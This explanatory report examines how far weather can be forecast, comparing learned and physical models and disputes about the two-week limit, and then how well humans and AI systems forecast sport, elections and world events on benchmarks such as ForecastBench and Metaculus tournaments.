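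Forecasts are still several days short of the limit. Meteorologists call a forecast useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal is at least 0.6, measured for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 km up. ECMWF's forecasts were useful for 7 days in the late 1980s and for about 10 days by 2018, a gain of about a day per decade. Hurricane forecasts improved even more. By 2016, the error in predicting an Atlantic storm's position five days ahead was smaller than the two-day error in 1990.

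Gaining the remaining three to five days would take 30 to 50 years at a rate of one day per decade. Penn State, where Zhang worked, also expected the gain to take decades.

### Forecasts learned from past weather

Since 2022, neural networks have become serious competitors to physical models. They train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, and learn to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours later. For longer forecasts, they use each prediction as the starting point for the next.

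In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's best single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. DeepMind's next system, GenCast, produces ensembles of forecasts, and it beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures. ECMWF put its own network, AIFS, into operation in 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% over physical models on some measures. *AICON* (2026) describes another global network in operational use.

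*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models beat the best physical models on standard measures of error for forecasts up to ten days ahead. The learned models also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. In one comparison, five three-day forecasts took 16 processor-hours with Pangu-Weather, a learned model from 2023, and 2,900 with a physical model of similar resolution.

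The lead looks smaller when measured in days. Pangu-Weather's forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days, about as long as ECMWF's physical forecasts did in 2018. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show which model is better, but they don't suggest that learned models have suddenly extended useful forecasts by several days.

Part of learned models' advantage on error scores comes from blurring their forecasts. If a storm could end up in either of two places, a network trained to minimise average error does best by predicting a weaker storm spread over both. GenCast and the ensemble version of AIFS mostly avoid this blurring. Learned models still do badly on extremes beyond any in their training data.

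### A claim of useful skill at 27 days

Vonich and Hakim (2025) argue in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* that the real limit is much further away. They used GraphCast to work out, after the event, which starting conditions would have given the best forecasts. To do this, they compared each forecast with the actual weather, traced the error back through the network and adjusted the starting conditions slightly. They repeated this dozens of times, beginning with two-day forecasts and adding three days at a time.

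For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%, which reduces the typical error to about 37% of its former size. Every forecast improved by at least 77%. Extending the procedure to 32 days for 61 of the starting times gave forecasts that stayed useful for 27.5 days on average.

The adjustments were about as large as the normal errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim conclude that large weather patterns are probably predictable at least a month ahead, and that thunderstorm-scale errors may affect them only weakly.

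But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the adjusted starting points required knowing the weather that followed. The adjustments may include the effects of storms that nobody could have predicted on day one. GraphCast's starting data contain only 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to match. This makes an accidental fit harder, but by less than it sounds, because the weather at one time and place is closely related to the weather nearby and a few hours later.

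The adjustments may also correct errors in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from the same starting conditions, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted data, but they accept that the rest probably includes corrections specific to GraphCast.

On average, the adjustments strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon data suggest that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak, so this strengthening makes physical sense. But adding the average adjustment to every starting point reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. Almost all of the improvement came from changes specific to each date, which could be found only in hindsight.

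### Do the networks miss the butterfly effect?

The *butterfly effect* here means the fast growth of tiny errors that limits how far ahead weather can be forecast. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found no trace of it in the AI model Pangu-Weather. They started forecasts with differences a thousandth the size of today's starting errors. The energy of those differences grew only about threefold in three days, ending about 100,000 times smaller than in a physical model. In a model like this, each halving of the starting error adds the same amount of forecast time, so there is no limit to how far ahead it could forecast.

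Their 2026 study tested six learned models, including GraphCast. Some showed fast early growth, but it was scattered evenly over the globe instead of following the rain. Much of it came from rounding errors on graphics processors, and in two of the models it disappeared on ordinary processors. Vonich and Hakim also ran into rounding errors, and had to calculate with more digits to extend their adjustments beyond 14 days.

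Selz and Craig attribute this to the training data. ERA5 contains errors a thousand times larger than the differences they were testing, so a network trained on it gets no examples of two nearly identical states developing differently. They consider physical models more reliable on this question.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the missing butterfly effect to data that leave out small patterns and fast changes. A network trained on these data learns the average effect of the missing detail on large patterns, without the rapid error growth. In a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks trained on all the detail showed a similar effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. The team also trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into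 the past. This should be practically impossible in the real atmosphere, where friction and mixing make small errors grow extremely fast when time runs backwards.

Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Its four versions step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With shorter steps, tiny errors grew more like they do in physical models, but the 1-hour version's forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Part of this loss could come from the network's own mistakes, which have more chances to build up because a nine-day forecast takes 216 one-hour steps instead of nine daily ones.

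These results make GraphCast weak evidence about whether a limit exists, because it lacks the process that is supposed to cause one. The results don't prove that the physical models are right about how strongly small errors affect large patterns. But no forecast made without hindsight has shown that a particular day's weather is predictable three or four weeks ahead, so the estimate of three to five more days is better supported.

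### What would decide the dispute

The most direct test of the two-week limit would be to find better starting conditions using only the weather up to the present, then forecast from them. If such forecasts stayed useful well beyond 15 days, the limit would be wrong. Vonich and Hakim say nobody yet knows whether this is possible in real time.

Researchers could also put the adjusted starting conditions into a detailed physical model, as Vonich and Hakim suggest. If its forecasts stayed accurate for three weeks or more, corrections specific to GraphCast couldn't explain that accuracy. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the physical model has its own faults.

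Training a network on a very long and detailed physical simulation wouldn't settle the matter. Selz and Craig note that the network would learn to imitate the simulation, including whatever limit the simulation has.

Better observations will eventually provide an answer, but at today's error sizes both kinds of model predict similar gains from better starting data. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect will dominate once starting errors fall to 10 to 20% of their present size, which may take decades. Large thunderstorm systems over North America might provide evidence sooner. They sometimes ruin forecasts for places further east, and small errors may already be the reason. If so, better starting data should improve those forecasts less than others.

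## Forecasting sport, politics and world events

Meteorologists can simulate a week of weather many times to see how much of it is chance, but nobody can do that for a football match or an election. Researchers instead compare forecasters with each other and with betting odds. These comparisons show which forecasts are most accurate, but not directly how far those are from the best possible forecast.

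### Sport and the betting odds

As a rough guide, the bookmakers' favourite wins about two thirds of games in American professional football and basketball and a little under 60% in baseball and ice hockey. In top-level soccer, favourites win about half their matches, partly because many end in draws. A low win rate for favourites can mean that luck has a large effect on results or that the teams are evenly matched.

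Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, compared real league results with those of an imaginary league in which all teams are equally good. If every game in an 82-game season were a coin toss, the teams' win totals would still have a standard deviation of √82/2, or about 4.5 wins. If the real standard deviation is 12 wins, chance accounts for (4.5/12)², or 14%, of the variance in win totals. In a 17-game season, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 2.1 wins, so if the real one is 3, chance accounts for 47% of the variance.

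Aoki and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 1,503 seasons in 198 leagues of basketball, soccer, volleyball and handball, and found a good deal of luck even in the most competitive championships. They think this partly explains why complicated forecasting models hardly beat simple ones.

*Ludometrics* (2018) measures luck in single matches and finds notably less of it in American professional basketball than in baseball or ice hockey. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin measured luck over whole seasons and rated American football high because its teams play few games. He also describes a "paradox of skill", in which the best teams are so similar in skill that luck decides most games between them.

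The toughest benchmark for a sports forecaster is the *closing odds*, the last odds offered before a match starts. Bettors who know more than the bookmaker can profit, and bookmakers move the odds in response to their bets, so the closing odds reflect most of what bettors know.

Suppose the closing odds are 1.80 on one team and 2.10 on the other, so that a winning £1 bet returns £1.80 or £2.10, stake included. The implied chances are 1/1.80 = 55.6% and 1/2.10 = 47.6%. They add up to 103.2% because the bookmaker takes a margin, and scaling them to 100% gives 53.8% and 46.2%. A bet on the favourite breaks even only if the team wins 55.6% of the time, so the 53.8% estimate has to be nearly two percentage points too low for the bettor to avoid a loss.

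A forecaster who knew that the true chance was 55.6% would have a Brier score of about 0.247, only 0.0003 better than the odds. That lead would reach 1.96 standard errors only after about 13,000 such matches. Published models generally match the closing odds at best, which suggests that the odds are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, but a model could have a real edge too small for the tests to detect.

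Fantasy football is a forecasting contest in which people pick a team of real players and score points for what those players do. *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026), a Reuters analysis, found that teams run by chatbots averaged 499 points in the first eight rounds of the English Premier League's 2026–27 game. The average human had 502, and the top 1,000 had about 75 more than the chatbots. If the top 1,000 are the current leaders, part of their lead is luck, because Reuters picked them by their results. Jonas Sand Labakk, who won the game in 2023–24, thinks models do worst at predicting how many minutes a player will play, which depends on injuries and managers' choices. If he is right, inside information would help models more than better calculation.

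### How tournaments score forecasters

A forecaster who answers easy questions gets a better Brier score than an equally good one who answers hard questions, so tournaments correct for difficulty. For questions taken from prediction markets, *ForecastBench*, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, then adds back the market's average Brier score across all such questions. It converts the result B into a *Brier Index*, 100 × (1 − √B). According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

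Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares two forecasters directly. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the formula for a question that resolves yes:

score = 100 × ln(a / b)

where a and b are the probabilities that the two gave to the event. Suppose one team says 60% and the other 66%. If the event happens, the first team scores 100 × ln(60/66) = −9.5. If it doesn't, the first team scores 100 × ln(40/34) = +16.3. If the true chance is 66%, the first team loses an average of only 0.8 points per question. The result of any one question is more than ten times as large as the difference in skill, so a short tournament says little about two forecasters who are nearly equal.

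### Superforecasters

Most research on forecasting skill goes back to a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers forecast world events. After each year, the project named the most accurate 2% *superforecasters* and put them in teams together. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group the following year. If the results had been pure luck, only about 2% would have.

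Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge and were more open to changing their minds. They also revised their forecasts more often and distinguished between more levels of probability. Working in teams with other good forecasters improved their accuracy further.

The same study measured how well forecasters told events that would happen from events that wouldn't. One way to measure this is to pick one event of each kind and check whether the one that happened got the higher probability. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that superforecasters told the two apart as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

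Waiting also improves a forecast without any extra skill. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared prediction-market prices ten days apart for 3,175 questions that have since been resolved. The Brier score fell from 0.0843 for the earlier prices to 0.0767 for the later ones, so ten days of news removed 9% of the error.

Expert knowledge of a subject doesn't guarantee more accurate forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about long-term risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. With so few questions, a modest difference could go undetected.

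### AI forecasters on ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test in which programs answer only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Each round has 500 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half from templates filled with data such as share prices or Wikipedia statistics. The human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered questions from a set of 200.

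Language models trailed superforecasters at first, but the gap narrowed quickly. In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of the field. If the trend continued, models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* contrasted two guesses from that time about when AI would match top forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two.

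In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the startup Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the measured one about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16%. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

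Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the programs had improved for two years while the human scores stayed the same. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and made few updates, although earlier research found that teams beat individuals. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warned that its own comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

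There are also doubts about the questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes live benchmarks for including questions about topics such as chess players' Elo ratings and podcast rankings. Good Judgment says that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, amount to looking up data.

### Copied prices and leaked answers

On ForecastBench's market questions, most competitors see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so they can score well by copying it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

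Dominus calculated what copying would earn. As of 11 August 2026, the scores on the Brier Index for market questions were:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The benchmark's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Nearly all of the ordinary models' apparent skill came from the price, which the superforecasters had also seen. The models would have done better by copying the price unchanged.

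Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is harder to beat than the price competitors saw because it is ten days newer. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi and the superforecasters did significantly better when tested separately, and neither lead is significant after correcting for the 527 tests. Dominus argues that separate tests are fair for these two because other people had singled them out in advance. But the superforecasters' lead comes from 57 questions, on which their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

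The Financial Times tested an AI system on forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system did about as well as the market, whose prices it relied on heavily. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

Tests on past events have a different problem, because the answer may already be in a model's training data or in a web page it finds. AIA Forecaster, an AI system, had a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. If leaks let it answer 3% of the questions perfectly, its score would improve by about 0.003, equal to its whole lead over superforecasters. In a live test on 64 markets in August 2025, it did about as well as the market, but the sample was too small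 to show which was better. In its review, Metaculus distrusts claims of parity based on such tests, and mentions an earlier system whose lead over a human crowd disappeared on other questions.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus avoids both problems by hiding the human forecasts and asking about future events. It compares a team of ten Pros, forecasters with excellent records on the site, with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had the last hour and a half.

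*FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, give the bot team's average score per question against the Pros:

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Equivalent mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 72% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 70% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 77% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 79% |
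| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 58% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 54% |

The last column converts each score into a forecasting error that would produce the same score on average. For example, a team that scores −20 does as badly as one that forecasts a 79% chance of heads on every fair coin toss while its opponents forecast 50%. The interval for summer 2026 is an estimate from the published significance test.

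The bots have therefore almost caught up with the Pros but have yet to beat them. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI models would pass the Pros in mid-2027. That projection was for single models with a standard prompt, while the best bots also have elaborate research software. In the summer results, Pros took the top four individual places, even though the 274 bots had many more chances of a lucky season than the ten Pros.

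Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, with other AIs second and fifth and humans third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The Hindustan Times notes that the humans who enter aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a superforecaster who works with one of the startups, calls such contests "more like exhibition results" than strict tests.

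### Are people already near the limit?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can't surpass people in forecasting by as much as it has in chess, where a computer wins by calculating far more. They think most of the remaining error in forecasting comes from chance in the events themselves, and that trained people are already close to the minimum possible error. In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they therefore predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

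The irreducible error in forecasting world events is surely large, but this doesn't show that people are close to it.

The scores so far are consistent with the prediction. The best bots have matched top human teams, and no live test shows them clearly ahead. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, says the prediction has been falsified or soon will be, and compares it with past claims about chess. That may happen soon, but equal scores don't falsify the prediction. However, the bots caught up within about two years, and under the prediction, the only reason they would have trouble going further is that the limit is near.

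The prediction uses elections as its example, but the evidence from them is weak. After the US midterms in November 2026, The Straits Times' *Most winnings on Polymarket midterm bets went to top 1% of bettors* reported an analysis finding that the main prediction markets had picked the winner in 91% of Senate races and 95% of House races, about the same as the average of six forecasting models. Most seats are safe, so almost any sensible method gets over 90% right, and there are too few close races to show which of two good methods is better. The similar accuracy could mean that both were close to the limit of what polls reveal, or only that most races were easy to call.

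One reply from critics is that human teams don't mark the ceiling. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its superforecaster score as a reference point that AI systems may exceed. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds predicted, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Correcting for a stable bias would improve on the crowd's forecasts, so the crowd had not reached the ceiling in at least those areas.

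Another reply is that the limit depends on the information a forecaster has, and programs can read more than people. Preseen's bot interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Metaculus question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says a program can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week. He also thinks bots still have easily fixable flaws, such as failing to read some web pages. Mantic, another startup, gives its system paywalled data.

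However, the prediction is hard to test because human teams can use the same tools. If a bot counts as a simple automated tool, a human team can copy its forecasts, so no bot could get far ahead of the team. The prediction is more informative if it refers to teams with only spreadsheets and search engines. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made their forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate, though this is weak evidence of how much superforecasters would gain.

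The critics can also say that small gains matter if someone makes many bets. Suppose a market puts an event at 50% and its real chance is 55%. Knowing this improves the Brier score by only 0.0025. A bettor who stakes 10% of their money on each such event, the share that makes it grow fastest, has an average growth rate per bet of

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005

or 0.5%. After 1,000 independent bets without fees, the typical bettor would have about 150 times as much money as at the start.

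According to the Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. With the edge above, this would take about 2,200 bets. The return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and the most profitable of many accounts are usually lucky as well as skilful. FutureSearch, a more typical example, had made 6% on $100,000 since June.

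Profits also depend on the skill of the other bettors. In the midterm races, 819 accounts on Polymarket took 91% of the winnings, while 99% of accounts lost a combined $15 million. As in poker, a program can make a lot of money from weak opponents without being much better than the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about accuracy even if AI forecasters make large profits.

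### Why a ceiling looks like slow progress

The bot team's score against the Pros rose by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then by one point in the next tournament. This pattern is consistent with a ceiling just above human level, but the one-point change is much smaller than the margin of error, so the bots could have improved by several points or got slightly worse.

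Suppose that the best possible forecaster would beat the Pros by one point per question in one world and by ten in another, and that the bots gain one point a year in both. A year from now, the bots would be about one point ahead in either world. The spring results imply that a single question's score has a standard deviation of about 18 points. To show a one-point lead at the 95% level, Metaculus would need roughly

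(1.96 × 18 / 1)² ≈ 1,250 questions

At about 100 shared questions per tournament and three tournaments a year, this would take over four years. Both the bots and the Pros would have changed by then.

A forecaster's benchmark score can also change as new questions are added. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published score on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts since 2024. The Brier Index adds back the average difficulty of all the questions, which newer questions had raised. About half of the market questions also have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for any forecaster to do better than the others.

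Disagreement between forecasters is a clearer sign of room for improvement. If two forecasters with the same information give 60% and 80%, they can't both be right. Their expected Brier scores average at least 0.01 worse than the best possible. The gap is smallest when the true chance is 70%, which puts each forecast off by 0.1, and the Brier score squares that error. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that a team of the two best bots did better than the best bot alone, so the best bot had not reached the limit. Part of the gain may have come from combining different information, since each bot does its own research. Adding more bots stopped helping at around ten, and by summer a team of all 274 scored −12 against the Pros.

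AI forecasters may also still trail top humans on harder kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought them worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Most tests also look only a few months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anybody to check.
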